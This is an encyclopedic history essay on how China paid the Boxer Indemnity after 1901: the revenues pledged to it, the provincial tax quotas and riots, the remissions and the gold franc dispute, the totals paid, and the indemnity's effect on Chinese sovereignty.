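China gave way in 1905, and on 2 July the powers accepted 8 million taels for their losses up to the end of 1904, with 4 per cent interest from 1 January 1905. At the average exchange rates for those three years, the shortfall on the regular charge and the arrears comes to about 7.4 million taels before interest, so the settlement covered roughly everything the powers had lost. Chang and Kao write that Prince Qing borrowed from the Hongkong and Shanghai Bank and repaid the powers in 1906. But Rockhill reported in *Minister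 Rockhill to the Secretary of State* that the United States had received its part on 18 July 1905.

For future payments, each power could choose silver at the London price, gold bills (written orders for payment in a gold currency) or telegraphic transfers, by which a bank cabled an order to pay abroad. Each power had to keep its chosen method until China paid off the debt. Britain, France, the United States, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands chose transfers in their own currencies, and Japan chose transfers in sterling. China could buy the foreign money wherever it was cheapest, but had to deliver the full amount on the due date. China also signed bonds denominated in gold.

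Article VI of the Protocol required the Chinese authorities in Shanghai to pay a commission of bankers, one for each power, which would divide the money. Under the new arrangement, China paid each government directly, which made the commission unnecessary. Rockhill pointed out that the American member, the International Banking Corporation, no longer had any work to do for its fee of half of 1 per cent.

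A dispute remained over the first half of 1905, when China had paid in silver. The banks and Shanghai's chief Chinese official had used slightly different exchange rates for 30 June. In correspondence printed by the Office of the Historian, one diplomat calculated the difference as £27,000 rather than £30,000 and suggested that China and the powers each pay half.

China carried the whole exchange risk after 1905, but it could also gain when silver rose. Koo compared the French exchange for 140 monthly payments between July 1905 and November 1917 with the Protocol rate, which he gave as 3.75 francs to the tael. The exchange favoured China in 66 months and went against it in 74. In the worst month, November 1914, a tael bought 3.03 francs, and in the best, August 1917, it bought 6.69.

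## Where China found the money

In Article VI of the Protocol, the powers named three Chinese revenues as security for the indemnity. China was already spending most of that revenue on older loans, soldiers and officials, so for the first ten years it paid the indemnity mainly by imposing quotas on the provinces, which raised the silver through new taxes.

### The three pledged revenues

The first revenue pledged to the indemnity was what the Maritime Customs had left after paying the older loans. The Customs collected about 30 million haikwan taels in 1902, and by Chang and Kao's figures the older loans cost 23.6 million a year. That left about 6 million, before deducting the service's running costs, towards the indemnity's first yearly payment of 18.8 million.

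To increase this balance, the powers let China raise its import duties to an effective 5 per cent. Under the Protocol, as printed in Directory and Chronicle, officials took the average market price of each product in 1897–1899, subtracted the duty and incidental expenses, and fixed the new duty as a sum of silver wherever they could. The duties now also covered goods that had previously entered free, except rice, foreign cereals and flour, and gold and silver. The new duties took effect in October 1902. As prices rose, the real rate fell below 5 per cent again, and in 1917 the Allied ministers in Beijing agreed to another revision to restore the 5 per cent rate.

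The second pledged revenue came from the native customs in the open ports, which the Maritime Customs now took over. Chinese officials opposed the transfer at first. Under a 1901 agreement, each Maritime Customs station took charge of the native customs offices within 50 li (about 25 kilometres), while those further away remained under Chinese officials. Jin (2023), in *Circle of fortune*, counts 22 stations that took over 24 main offices and 120 smaller ones at the start of 1902.

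The new managers put the tax rules in writing, simplified the procedures and dismissed surplus staff. Yearly revenue at Santuao in Fujian rose from 11,000 taels before the transfer to 80,000 in 1906, and it doubled at two other Fujian offices. Jin found few such comparisons because most native customs offices had no official accounts from before 1902. Some of the increase may therefore be money that traders had always paid but collectors had kept for themselves.

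The third pledged revenue was the salt gabelle, apart from the portion that already secured other foreign loans. Hart estimated the whole salt revenue at 13.5 million taels a year and the native customs at 2.7 million.

A pledge gave the creditors a claim on a revenue, but it did not put foreigners in charge of collecting it. The foreign role varied widely:

| Revenue | Pledged for the indemnity | Foreign role before the revolution of 1911 |
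|---|---|---|
| Maritime Customs | Yes, after the older loans | Foreign staff assessed the duties, but Chinese banks received them |
| Native customs within 50 li of a Maritime Customs station | Yes | The Maritime Customs ran the offices |
| Native customs elsewhere | No | None |
| Salt gabelle | Yes, except the part pledged earlier | Hart's supervision of a few districts under the 1898 loan |
| Likin | No | Hart's supervision of a few districts under the 1898 loan |

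Foreigners began helping to run the salt administration as a whole only in 1913, when a new group of foreign lenders made this a condition of a large loan.

### The provincial quotas

Salt money had been paying soldiers and officials, so if the court sent it to the creditors it had to find their wages elsewhere. In 1901 it divided the bill among the provinces and left the governors to decide how to raise their shares. Xinmin Weekly (2021), a Shanghai magazine, lists the quotas:

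| Province | Yearly quota (million taels) |
|---|---:|
| Jiangsu | 2.5 |
| Sichuan | 2.2 |
| Guangdong | 2.0 |
| Zhejiang | 1.4 |
| Jiangxi | 1.4 |
| Hubei | 1.2 |
| Anhui | 1.0 |
| Eleven other provinces, 0.3 to 0.9 each | 6.9 |
| Guizhou | 0.2 |
| Total | 18.8 |

The total nearly matches the yearly charge for 1902–1910. The seven provinces with the largest quotas owed 62 per cent of the total, and all lay outside the area of the fighting. Jiangsu, Jiangxi, Anhui and Hubei, which Liu Kunyi and Zhang Zhidong had kept out of the war, owed 6.1 million taels between them. The court had based the quotas on what each province could pay, regardless of its part in the uprising.

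### From the taxpayer to the creditor

A villager in Sichuan helped pay the indemnity when he bought salt, because the price now included a surcharge of a few copper coins per catty (about 600 grams). The merchant passed the surcharge to the salt officials, who sent it to the provincial treasury in Chengdu. The treasury combined it with other taxes and sent the province's share of the indemnity to Shanghai. It often used a draft from one of the Shanxi banks, Chinese firms that moved money between provinces, to avoid carrying silver more than a thousand miles.

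The daotai, Shanghai's chief Chinese official, collected the provinces' money and made monthly payments to the commission of foreign bankers. The commission gave China receipts and handled the bonds. China owed interest only twice a year and principal once a year, so the foreign banks could hold its monthly payments for some time before they fell due.

The bankers took silver until the settlement of 1905. After that, the daotai bought foreign currency or silver bills, whichever each government had chosen. China's payments to the United States for 1913 went through the International Banking Corporation, which deposited them with the Assistant Treasurer of the United States in New York, according to letters in *The Acting Secretary of State to the Chinese Chargé d'Affaires* (US State Department, 1914).

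### If China fell short

Article VI contained no provision for a missed payment. The bankers could receive and divide money, but they had no right to collect a tax or take over a customs house. The court had to make up any shortfall, and could press a governor whose quota was late, move money from another fund or borrow. If that failed, the foreign ministers could protest together, and their governments had troops in Zhili and warships in the ports.

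The exchange dispute of 1902–1905 partly tested how the powers would respond to a shortfall, and none of them seized a revenue office. China had kept delivering the scheduled silver, and the powers might have reacted more harshly if it had stopped paying altogether. To pay for the settlement, the court borrowed £1 million from the Hongkong and Shanghai Bank at 5 per cent over 20 years, according to Xinmin Weekly.

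Another shortfall began in Shanghai. The daotai, Cai Naihuang, had deposited public money in Chinese banks, several of which collapsed in 1910 after speculating in rubber shares. He asked Beijing for an advance of about 2 million taels to cover an indemnity payment. The court dismissed him and ordered him to recover the deposits, and his withdrawals helped to bring down one of the largest remaining banks. Officials took the indemnity dates so seriously because the court could punish them, as it did Cai, even though foreign bankers could not.

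### How heavy the burden was

The indemnity was a large expense for the central government but a small share of China's national income. The table compares the scheduled payment of 18.8 million taels, excluding exchange losses and payments on older loans, with several estimates.

| Measure | Estimate (million taels a year) | Indemnity as a share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Central revenue, 1902 | 60–90 | 21–31% |
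| Revenue reported to Beijing, about 1901 | 88 | 21% |
| Total government revenue, 1908 | 292 | 6% |
| National income, 1880s | 2,800–3,300 | 0.6–0.7% |

The estimate of central revenue is the weakest. It is based on the assumption that the Maritime Customs supplied between a third and a half of central revenue in 1902, as it did over its whole history. The Qing also did not clearly separate central from provincial money, because Beijing claimed taxes that the provinces collected and then told the provinces to spend them.

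Hart's 88 million taels included only the revenue that governors reported. Liu Zenghe's *晚清外销财政管控中的部省博弈*, a Chinese study of the struggle over off-book revenue, describes how the provinces concealed income from the Board of Revenue and how the court sent senior officials to extract it. Zaize, finance minister in the dynasty's last years, complained that the capital and the provinces were deceiving each other. Members of the new national assembly who examined the budget said that local governments guarded against the centre as if it were a robber.

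The figure for 1908 is the historian Wang Yeh-chien's estimate of all taxes, including those that never appeared in reports to Beijing. It is more than three times Hart's total, but nobody can say how much of the difference came from new taxes, rising prices or better information. Xinmin Weekly calculates that the whole debt, with interest and local compensation, was twelve times the government's yearly revenue. That comparison uses a revenue figure close to Hart's and sets 39 years of payments against one year's income.

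The lower figure for national income is Chang Chung-li's estimate for the 1880s, and the higher is Albert Feuerwerker's later revision. Both rest on scattered data about harvests and wages. Prices and probably output had risen by 1902, so the indemnity's share of income was likely a little smaller. The yearly charge came to less than a twentieth of a tael, or under two grams of silver, for each of China's 400 million people.

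The Qing state struggled to find the money. It collected perhaps a tenth of national income in total, could not increase its tariff, and depended on local collectors who kept part of what they took. The indemnity also did not benefit the people who paid it, whereas the same amount spent on schools or railways in China would have returned to Chinese teachers and workers as wages.

### New taxes and surcharges

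The provinces raised the money from whatever was easiest to tax. They added surcharges to the land tax and to salt, opium, tobacco, alcohol, tea and sugar, and introduced taxes on houses and shops. Salt was the most dependable source because every family needed it. A salt surcharge took a larger share of poor people's income, since they ate about as much salt as rich people.

Officials and merchants also bargained over the salt surcharge. *清末盐斤加价与官商博弈* (Zhong Li, 2018) uses the archive of Nanbu county in Sichuan to follow their negotiations over the amount and over which price it applied to. The rate the court announced in Beijing could therefore differ from what a customer paid at a county market.

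Kuroda (1983), in *清末湖北省財政の分権的展開*, a Japanese study of Hubei's finances, finds that the province met the costs of two indemnities and a new army mostly by taxing the movement and consumption of goods. It could do so because commerce was growing at Hankou (Hankow), its major river port. Hubei also made large profits from minting copper coins. Because of this success, the court made further demands on the province for military spending, which interfered with its ordinary administration and led to conflict with Beijing.

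The minting profits were a hidden tax. A new ten-cash coin contained much less metal than ten of the traditional one-cash copper coins, and the provincial mint kept the difference. As the provinces issued more of the new coins, their value fell. Villagers who sold grain for copper then needed more coins to pay a tax set in silver, even if the silver rate had not changed.

### Tax riots

One of the first revolts against the new levies took place in southern Zhili in 1902. Villagers in Guangzong county refused to pay compensation for damaged churches, which local settlements required on top of the main indemnity. Their leader, Jing Tingbin, held a military degree. Zhao Sanduo, whose men had first used the slogan "Support the Qing, destroy the foreigners", joined him. The rebels now proposed to overthrow the Qing as well as destroy the foreigners. Yuan Shikai, by then governor-general of Zhili,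 sent troops against them. The authorities executed Jing, and Zhao died in prison.

Unrest was more frequent towards the end of the decade. Hu Cheng (1998), in *晚清新政時期民變的原因及歷史特徵*, cites a count of almost one disturbance every two and a half days between 1907 and 1911. Crowds refused levies, beat officials, closed their shops in protest and seized rice. Most disturbances were short and had no political programme or firm organisation. Cen Chunxuan, the acting governor-general of Sichuan, found them harder to suppress than the rebellions of the 1850s and 1860s, when killing the chief leaders had usually scattered their followers.

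Hu doubts that government levies alone explain the riots, partly because so few rioters joined the revolutionaries trying to overthrow the dynasty. The dates support his doubt. If the indemnity had been the main cause, the worst unrest should have come near the beginning, because the scheduled payment did not rise between 1902 and 1910, and strong silver made it cheapest in 1906 and 1907. Meanwhile, the cost of new schools, police and soldiers kept growing, and so did the effect of debased copper coins. Villagers at Laiyang in Shandong rose in 1910 over new taxes and public grain reserves that they accused local managers of stealing.

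The indemnity still contributed to the riots. It used up revenue that could have paid for the reforms, so the provinces had to raise more taxes for schools and police. But villagers seldom knew how much of a surcharge went to foreign creditors, and historians usually cannot tell either.

### Research on local effects

Jin uses the 50-li rule as a natural experiment to study the offices that changed hands in 1902. He compares 116 counties near Maritime Customs stations. In about 16 of them, the Maritime Customs took over at least one native customs office. Night-time light, a common substitute for missing income data, was about 48 per cent brighter in these counties in 2000–2010 than in otherwise similar neighbours. The result also holds when he predicts the transfers from the share of each county that fell inside a 25-kilometre circle around a station, which reduces the risk that the Customs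 had simply inherited offices in promising places.

Jin attributes the difference to habits of honest administration. Firms in the affected counties appear less prone to corruption in a modern survey, and courts there published fewer corruption cases after a 2014 transparency rule. The court figures are ambiguous, since fewer cases can also mean fewer prosecutions. The sample is small, and a war, a revolution and decades of state planning separate the customs offices from the satellite images. Jin controls for distance to the nearest treaty port, but being close to a port may have brought advantages he does not control for. His results also concern how officials collected a tax, so they do not show how much a county lost because the proceeds went abroad.

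*A Thirst for Silver* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier period that is relevant to taxes fixed in silver. In the early nineteenth century, wars in Spanish America reduced the world's silver supply. Using county records and old trade routes, the paper finds that silver prices and unrest both rose more in counties further from Guangzhou (Canton), then the only port legally open to Western trade. This makes it more plausible that currency trouble contributed to the riots of the 1900s, although the later trouble arose because the provinces had issued too much copper.

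### The plan to trade likin for a higher tariff

A higher tariff would have spread the cost more widely than salt surcharges and been easier to collect. In the Protocol, China had agreed to negotiate new commercial treaties, and foreign merchants most wanted likin, the inland transit tax, abolished. In September 1902, the British negotiator James Mackay and the Chinese commissioners Lü Haihuan and Sheng Xuanhuai agreed that Britain would accept a much higher duty at the port if China abolished likin.

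The United States made the same bargain on 8 October 1903. In the treaty, printed in the US State Department's *A Proclamation*, China agreed to remove every likin office and barrier on its roads, railways and waterways. In return, it could add a surtax of one and a half times the 5 per cent import duty, for a total of 12.5 per cent. Export duties could not exceed 7.5 per cent. Once an importer had paid the duty and surtax, his goods would be free of all other taxes anywhere in China.

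China imported about 315 million taels' worth of goods in 1902, so an import surtax of 7.5 per cent could have produced at most about 24 million. Hart had estimated likin revenue at 16 million. On these figures the government would have gained by replacing likin with the surtax, but the governors collected more likin than they reported and would have lost the unreported part too.

The provinces would also have lost control of the money. Deng, in *The Merit of Misfortune*, compares 266 prefectures and finds that likin grew fastest and lasted longest where there had been the most fighting in the Taiping Rebellion of the 1850s and 1860s. Local authorities had created the tax to pay for their own defence and kept it afterwards. The Maritime Customs would have collected the surtax at the ports, and the provinces would have had to trust Beijing to share it. A document in *The British Commercial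 Treaty with China* shows that the commissioners tried to reassure them by asking the throne to have the Board of Revenue find out how much likin each province had sent away and how much it had kept, so that it could divide the new income fairly. The throne approved, but this required the governors to disclose accounts they had been hiding for decades.

The foreign side of the bargain failed first. Neither treaty could change the tariff until every power with treaty rights in China accepted the same terms. Without this condition, a power that stayed out would have kept the 5 per cent duty while its merchants still benefited from the end of likin, and every other power could have claimed the lower duty under its most-favoured-nation clause. Japan signed a similar treaty in 1903, but France, Germany and Russia never accepted the exchange. China therefore kept likin until 1931 and had to pay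 the indemnity without the higher tariff.

### The Customs begins to hold the money

The quota system broke down when revolution spread from Hubei in October 1911. Provinces that declared independence stopped sending money to Shanghai, and both sides in the fighting needed the duties collected in the ports. Francis Aglen, who had just succeeded Hart, had his commissioners deposit the duties in foreign banks in his name. The revolutionaries mostly accepted this because the duties secured foreign loans, and interfering with them could have given the powers a reason to intervene.

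In January 1912 the foreign ministers and the Chinese government made the arrangement formal. Aglen's service would now collect the duties as well as assess them, and send the money to Shanghai. British, German and Russian banks there would hold it and pay the older loans first, then the indemnity. The government could withdraw only what was left, and only with the foreign ministers' consent. The creditors now had leverage they had lacked in 1901, because these banks held the money. Chang and Kao describe how, in the 1920s, France considered having the banks withhold customs money from China in a dispute over payment in gold.

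China fell behind on the indemnity during the revolution. In November 1912 Aglen told Yuan Shikai, president of the new republic, that he could meet the loans and the indemnity from the Maritime and native customs if he received another 400,000 taels a month. Papers Past's *China's Finances*, a newspaper cable, gives this sum as £120,000, about twice what 400,000 taels were worth at that year's exchange rate. Customs revenue had reached about 40 million taels, a third more than in 1902, so Aglen could pay most of the indemnity from duties his own staff collected, without waiting for the provinces.

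## What was paid, returned and cancelled

China never paid the full 982 million taels scheduled in the Protocol. The United States began returning part of its share in 1909, and China stopped paying Germany and Austria-Hungary when it went to war with them in 1917. During the 1920s most of the other creditors agreed to return or waive payments, usually on condition that China spent the money in an agreed way.

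### The American remission of 1908

Liang Cheng, the Chinese minister in Washington, spent three years pressing Theodore Roosevelt's administration to return the part of the American claim that exceeded its real costs. In 1905 Roosevelt told him that Elihu Root, the new secretary of state, shared the late John Hay's wish to give the excess back. In May 1907 Root asked the War and Navy Departments to revise their claims.

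Congress passed a joint resolution on 25 May 1908, printed in the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to Minister Rockhill* (1908). It let the president reduce China's bond from $24,440,778.81 to $13,655,492.69, a cut of about $10.79 million. Congress reserved $2 million of the money the United States was keeping for Americans whose claims officials had rejected, and who could now take them to court. *The Assistant Secretary of the Treasury (Gilbert) to the Secretary of State* reports that these claimants won $824,164 and that the Treasury had returned the other $1.18 million to China by July 1917. The reduction and this return add up to the $11.96 million that histories usually give for the remission of 1908.

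That figure covers only principal. Under Roosevelt's executive order of December 1908, included in the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Chinese Minister* (1908), China went on paying its full instalments, and each year the United States kept $539,588.76 and returned the rest. The yearly return began at $483,095 and was due to reach $1.38 million in the 1930s. With interest, the returns planned up to 1940 came to about $28.9 million, or 63 per cent of what China still had to pay the United States.

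Finch (1924) explains in *Remission of the Chinese Indemnity* that China kept paying the full instalments because Beijing had already arranged to collect enough revenue for them and did not want to reopen those arrangements. The remission therefore gave Chinese taxpayers no relief.

The returned money went to education. In July 1908 the Chinese foreign ministry promised to send 100 students a year to the United States for four years, and at least 50 a year after that. The American consul-general in Shanghai received the money each month and signed it over to Tsinghua (Tsing Hua), a school that opened in a former imperial garden in Beijing in 1911. Tsinghua prepared students to enter American universities as third-year students, and the money also paid their expenses abroad. The school later offered full degrees and became Tsinghua University.

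In 1909, 47 of 630 candidates won places to study in the United States. About 1,300 students had gone by 1937, fewer than the roughly 1,650 that the promise of 1908 implied. The students included the philosopher Hu Shih, the linguist Yuen Ren Chao and the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen.

### Generosity and American control

For decades most historians wrote that the United States had made a reasonable claim, returned the surplus out of friendship, and left a grateful China free to choose education. Roosevelt had told Congress much the same in December 1907, when he said the government had always meant to revise its claim once it knew the real costs. Hunt's *The American Remission of the Boxer Indemnity* (1972) challenged this account using Chinese and American diplomatic records.

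Hunt argues that Hay deliberately inflated the American claim to twice the real losses. The Treasury's later figures support that ratio, since the United States kept about $12.5 million of the original $24.4 million after both returns. Private claimants received only $2.8 million, so most of the money kept was for the government's own costs. The evidence about Hay's motive is weaker, because Hunt had to infer it from Hay's instructions to his negotiators. Hay's wish to return the excess also gives some support to Roosevelt's version.

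The evidence that the remission was not spontaneous is stronger, because Liang's reports to Beijing describe his campaign for it. Chang and Kao instead present the remission as a reward for the 8 million taels that China agreed in 1905 to pay for exchange losses. But Liang had written to Beijing about the excess by May 1905, two months before that settlement.

Hunt's case is strongest on who chose how to spend the money. Congress had set no conditions, and Liang thought China should decide for itself. Rockhill, the American minister in Beijing, feared that Qing officials would squander the money and campaigned to restrict it to education. Yuan Shikai and Xu Shichang, the governor-general of Manchuria, wanted to spend it in Manchuria, where Xu had been planning a development bank. They sent the official Tang Shaoyi to Washington to propose this.

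Rockhill obtained the promise about students before Tang reached Washington. On 15 July 1908 Rockhill reported that the Chinese plan was "in accordance with department's instructions", which makes it hard to believe that China chose the plan freely. Root sent draft regulations for the programme in August, and he made no concessions to Tang when he finally saw him in December.

Some Americans were frank about what their country stood to gain. Edmund James, the president of the University of Illinois, had told Roosevelt that whichever nation educated China's young people would win the most moral and commercial influence there. Many Chinese students were going to Japan at the time.

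### The suspension of 1917 and the cancelled shares

China declared war on Germany and Austria-Hungary in August 1917. On 8 September the Allied ministers in Beijing agreed that China could suspend its indemnity payments to their governments for five years from 1 December. They also agreed to treat the German and Austro-Hungarian shares as cancelled, and the peace settlement of 1919 made the cancellation permanent.

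The two cancelled shares made up almost 21 per cent of the indemnity. On the original schedule, China would have paid about 138 million taels on them between 1918 and 1940. It could now spend this money without asking a foreign government for permission.

Russia's share was the largest. In December 1918 the new Soviet government issued a decree abolishing it, but in 1923 the Soviet envoy Lev Karakhan arrived in Beijing expecting to influence how China spent the money. A draft agreement of March 1924 stated that the Soviet Union renounced the Russian share. Chinese newspapers published the terms, which were popular. The final agreement at the end of May also required China to put the money into an education fund run by two Chinese members and one Soviet member. Their decisions had to be unanimous, so the Soviet member could veto any use of the money.

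### The other creditors follow

In July 1922 the British government told Parliament that it knew of no remission except the American one of 1908 (Hansard, 1922). Within about three years all the larger creditors had announced or negotiated one. John MacMurray, head of the State Department's Far Eastern division, told a congressional committee that other governments had at first resented the American remission because it had won the United States so much goodwill, but now wanted to copy it.

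Congress authorised a second remission on 21 May 1924, while China was still negotiating with Karakhan. It covered all indemnity payments due to the United States from October 1917. The unpaid principal was $6,137,552.90, and with interest the payments came to about $12.5 million. China again chose to spend the money on education, with more emphasis on science. Because rival governments were fighting over the country, the money went to the China Foundation, a board of Chinese and American citizens, rather than to the government in Beijing.

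Before the British government had decided what to do with the indemnity money, the MP Sir John Rees asked for an assurance that it would not be "squandered upon educating Chinese students in England" (Hansard, *Boxer Indemnity*). In December 1922 Britain announced that it would use its remaining share for purposes that benefited both Britain and China. In May 1924 the prime minister still could not say when the bill to arrange this would reach Parliament (Hansard, 1924).

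China meanwhile paid £34,247 a month into a special account at the Hongkong and Shanghai Bank, which held more than £2.2 million by the end of 1927. British officials disagreed over who should receive the money. The Colonial Office wanted a large part for Hong Kong University, and the Foreign Office suggested £200,000. The Nationalist government, which took power in 1928, asked for complete control and offered to turn it into an endowment for education. Most of the money eventually went into Chinese railways.

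### The gold franc dispute

France, Italy, Belgium and Spain had chosen in 1905 to be paid in francs. When payments resumed at the end of 1922, the franc had lost much of its value, so China could buy the same number of francs with far less silver. The four governments insisted on being paid at the franc's old gold value. By early 1925 a dollar bought about 19 francs, compared with just over five before the war, so paying at the old value would cost China almost four times as much as paying in current francs.

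France offered to spend the money on Sino-French schools and on repaying the East Asian creditors of the Industrial Bank of China, a French bank that had failed. When China refused, France withheld its ratification of a 1922 Washington treaty that would have let China add a surtax to its import duties. It also threatened to have the foreign banks in China hold back customs revenue, which the British minister, Ronald Macleay, opposed because that revenue also paid the other creditors. France did hold up some surplus salt revenue deposited in a French bank.

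Wellington Koo, the acting foreign minister, argued in December 1923 that "gold" meant the currencies of the creditor countries, whatever their exchange rates. During the war, the creditors had accepted francs at rates that favoured China. Macleay found parts of Koo's note specious but thought the Chinese case plausible enough for arbitration. Aglen, the Inspector General of the Customs, thought China was wrong. The United States also sided with the creditors who demanded gold, according to the U.S. State Department's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States, 1924*.

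Koo had the better argument about the method of payment, since each creditor had agreed in 1905 to keep the method it chose. The creditors could reply that the Protocol called the whole indemnity a gold debt. But they had already made China bear the cost when silver fell, and under their interpretation China would also bear the cost of a falling franc.

Chinese politicians were afraid to compromise because Luo Wengan, a finance minister, had gone to prison after settling a dispute over Austrian loans. Three courts later cleared him. Duan Qirui, back in power as head of a provisional government, finally settled with France in April 1925. China would pay the French share in American dollars, which were still convertible into gold. The Industrial Bank would use the money to back bonds for its East Asian creditors, and some of the money would go to education. Chinese officials could inspect the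 bank's books.

Many Chinese saw this as a surrender, and the historian Wang Shu-huai later called it a failure. Chang and Kao defend Duan because the settlement cleared the way for an international conference on China's tariff. They add that Aglen had been withholding the French instalments at the gold rate throughout the dispute, so the government could not use the disputed money. This explains why a government short of cash wanted to settle. The tariff conference is a weaker defence because it broke up in 1926 without a treaty.

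### Who controlled the returned money

Italy and Belgium made similar settlements in 1925. China would pay in dollars through joint banks, and commissions would supervise the spending. The table shows what happened to each of the ten largest shares. The remaining creditors together held less than 0.1 per cent of the indemnity.

| Creditor | Share (%) | What it gave up | Use of the money | Who decided |
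|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Russia | 28.97 | The rest of its share, under the 1924 agreement | Education | Chinese and Soviet board, with a Soviet veto |
| Germany | 20.02 | All payments after 1917 | Unrestricted | China |
| France | 15.75 | The rest of its share, 1925 | Repaying a French bank's creditors; education | France and China |
| Britain | 11.25 | Payments from December 1922 | Mainly railways | Britain set the purposes |
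| Japan | 7.73 | The rest of its share, 1924 | Cultural projects | Mainly Japan |
| United States | 7.32 | Its excess claim from 1909; everything due from October 1917 | Education and science | United States and China, then a joint board |
| Italy | 5.91 | The rest of its share, 1925 | Steel bridges and other public works | Joint commission |
| Belgium | 1.89 | The rest of its share, 1925 | Mainly railway material made in Belgium | Joint commission |
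| Austria-Hungary | 0.89 | All payments after 1917 | Unrestricted | China |
| Netherlands | 0.17 | The rest of its share | Harbour works, land reclamation and Chinese studies at Leiden | Netherlands and China |

China had full control only over the two cancelled shares. Some of the other remissions helped the creditors' own economies. Belgian factories received the orders for railway material, and the French money saved a French bank's reputation.

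### How much China paid

China kept paying until 1938, a year after Japan invaded. The original schedule ran to the end of 1940, even without the five-year suspension, so China stopped before it had paid everything. Chang and Kao nevertheless call the debt discharged in 1938. Britain and the United States gave up their remaining rights under the Protocol in treaties of January 1943, and Italy did so in its 1947 peace treaty.

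The published totals differ mainly because they measure different things:

| Amount (million taels) | What it includes |
|---:|---|
| 450 | The principal only |
| 982.2 | Principal and interest, if China had paid every creditor on schedule until 1940 |
| 668.7 | A common estimate of what China actually paid, with interest |
| About 310 | Payments due before the 1917 suspension, minus the American returns up to then |

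Some accounts give the total as about 1 billion yuan, the republic's silver dollars. A haikwan tael was worth roughly 1.5 yuan, so this is close to the estimate of 668.7 million taels.

That estimate very probably includes money that the creditors gave back. The schedule required about 319 million taels up to the suspension. Payments from December 1922 to the end of 1938, without the German and Austro-Hungarian shares, would have added 330 to 370 million, depending on whether the higher charge planned for 1932 began on time or five years late. The total is therefore 650 to 690 million taels. If the estimate had left out just the Russian share after 1922, it would have been below 560 million.

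About 310 million taels, a little under half of the 668.7 million, went to foreign governments before the suspension and never came back. China paid most of the other 360 million after 1922, and the creditors returned it or set it aside for agreed purposes. Some of this money also left the country, for example to pay for Belgian goods. These figures are in the Protocol's taels, so they leave out gains and losses from changes in the price of silver.

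### Was it "nothing but bad"?

In *The Boxer Indemnity: "Nothing but Bad"* (2006), the historian Frank King finds that the indemnity's first results in China were chaotic and contradictory. Prince Qing, the chief Chinese negotiator, needed a loan of 10,000 taels a month, which Hart arranged with the Hongkong and Shanghai Bank. In Shanxi the Protestant missions refused compensation for the Christians who had died, and the provincial authorities agreed to pay 50,000 taels a year for a Western-style university instead.

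The scholarships are the best evidence against King's verdict. They paid to train scientists, engineers and scholars whom China badly needed, and Tsinghua outlasted the debt. The American conditions also protected the money in a way Rockhill could not have foreseen. Rival generals fought over Beijing and its revenue after 1916, but they could not easily take Tsinghua's money for their armies because it came through the American consul-general. A Qing development bank in Manchuria might not have survived those years.

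But the money returned for scholarships was a small part of the indemnity. In 1909 the United States sent back the equivalent of about 650,000 taels, or 3.5 per cent of that year's total indemnity charge. Chinese taxpayers had supplied the money, and without an indemnity China could have used it to send students abroad itself. King's verdict is therefore fair for the indemnity as a whole, but too harsh for the small part that paid for Tsinghua and its students.

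## Whether the uprising left China with more or less control

At the end of 1902 the Qing court was back in Beijing and still ruled in its own name, but it had less control over China than before the uprising. Foreign soldiers held the road from the capital to the sea, a Russian army occupied Manchuria, and indemnity payments were due to continue for more than three decades. Chinese writers have since argued about whether the uprising had other effects besides these losses. Some have credited the Boxers with saving the country from partition, and others have traced reform and revolution to the defeat.

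### China in 1899 and 1902

| Matter | 1899 | 1902 |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Five leased areas on the coast; spheres of influence | The same leases and spheres; larger foreign concessions in Tianjin; Russian occupation of Manchuria |
| Foreign troops | Mainly in the leased areas | Also in the legation quarter, between Beijing and the coast, and in Manchuria |
| Revenue | Maritime Customs and some likin pledged to foreign loans | Most of the salt gabelle and the native customs near the ports pledged as well |
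| Tariffs | A treaty rate of 5 per cent, lower in practice | A real 5 per cent from October, still set by treaty |
| Courts | Extraterritoriality | Extraterritoriality, with a British promise to give it up after legal reform |
| Armed forces | Five Guards Army divisions in the north; forts at Dagu; free import of arms | Yuan Shikai's division intact and others broken; no forts at Dagu; no arms imports until 1903 |
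| Authority over the provinces | Governors held much of the money and many of the troops | Governors had also refused a war decree and kept their posts |

China gained a little in two of these areas. The tariff revision brought in more money, though the powers allowed it so that China could pay the indemnity. In the commercial treaty of September 1902, Britain promised to give up extraterritoriality once it was satisfied with Chinese laws and courts. The United States and Japan made similar promises in 1903. Britain and the United States kept the right until 1943.

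The change in the court's authority over the provinces is the hardest to judge. The southern governors had defied its war decree without punishment, but the court could still transfer governors to other posts. In 1907 it brought Zhang Zhidong and Yuan Shikai to Beijing as grand councillors, which separated them from the provinces where they had built their armies.

Some of the losses China faced in 1902 were temporary. The powers had already given up Tianjin, and Russia had agreed in April to leave Manchuria in three stages over eighteen months. The garrisons and the debt were to last longer.

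### Did the uprising make subordination worse?

In 2006 Yuan Weishi, a retired philosophy professor in Guangzhou, wrote that the Boxers had torn up railways, cut telegraph lines and murdered foreigners and Chinese, and that these crimes had brought disaster on the country. Supporters of this view can point to two later wars on Chinese soil that began with foreign armies that had been there since 1900 or 1901.

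The foreign garrisons link the uprising to the war that began in 1937. Japan kept troops around Beijing and Tianjin under Article IX of the Protocol, and when the powers returned Tianjin in 1902 they secured the right to hold exercises, usually without telling the Chinese authorities. In 1936 Japan roughly tripled this garrison to more than 5,000 men and put some of them at Fengtai, a railway junction outside Beijing that was not one of the twelve places in the Protocol. On the night of 7 July 1937 a company from Fengtai was exercising near the Marco Polo Bridge, south-west of the city, when its men heard shots and found a soldier missing. He soon came back, but the Japanese had already demanded to search the nearby walled town of Wanping. The fighting that followed grew into a full war, and within about a month Japan controlled Beijing and Tianjin.

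The Protocol gave Japan a legal reason to have soldiers there, but Japan had other ways into north China. Its army seized Manchuria in 1931 and fought its way to the Great Wall in 1933 without any right under the Protocol. Other powers kept garrisons on the same terms and did not use them to start a war. Without the uprising, Japan would probably still have pressed into north China in the 1930s, but the fighting would have started somewhere else, perhaps further from the capital.

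Manchuria is better evidence for the critics. Russia already had a lease and a railway there in 1899, but it had no excuse to send in a large army until the attacks of 1900. It completed the first stage of its withdrawal in 1902, then stopped in April 1903 and presented China with new demands. Japan, which had signed an alliance with Britain in January 1902, offered to recognise Russia's railway interests in Manchuria if Russia accepted Japanese control in Korea. The talks failed, and Japan attacked the Russian fleet at Port Arthur in February 1904.

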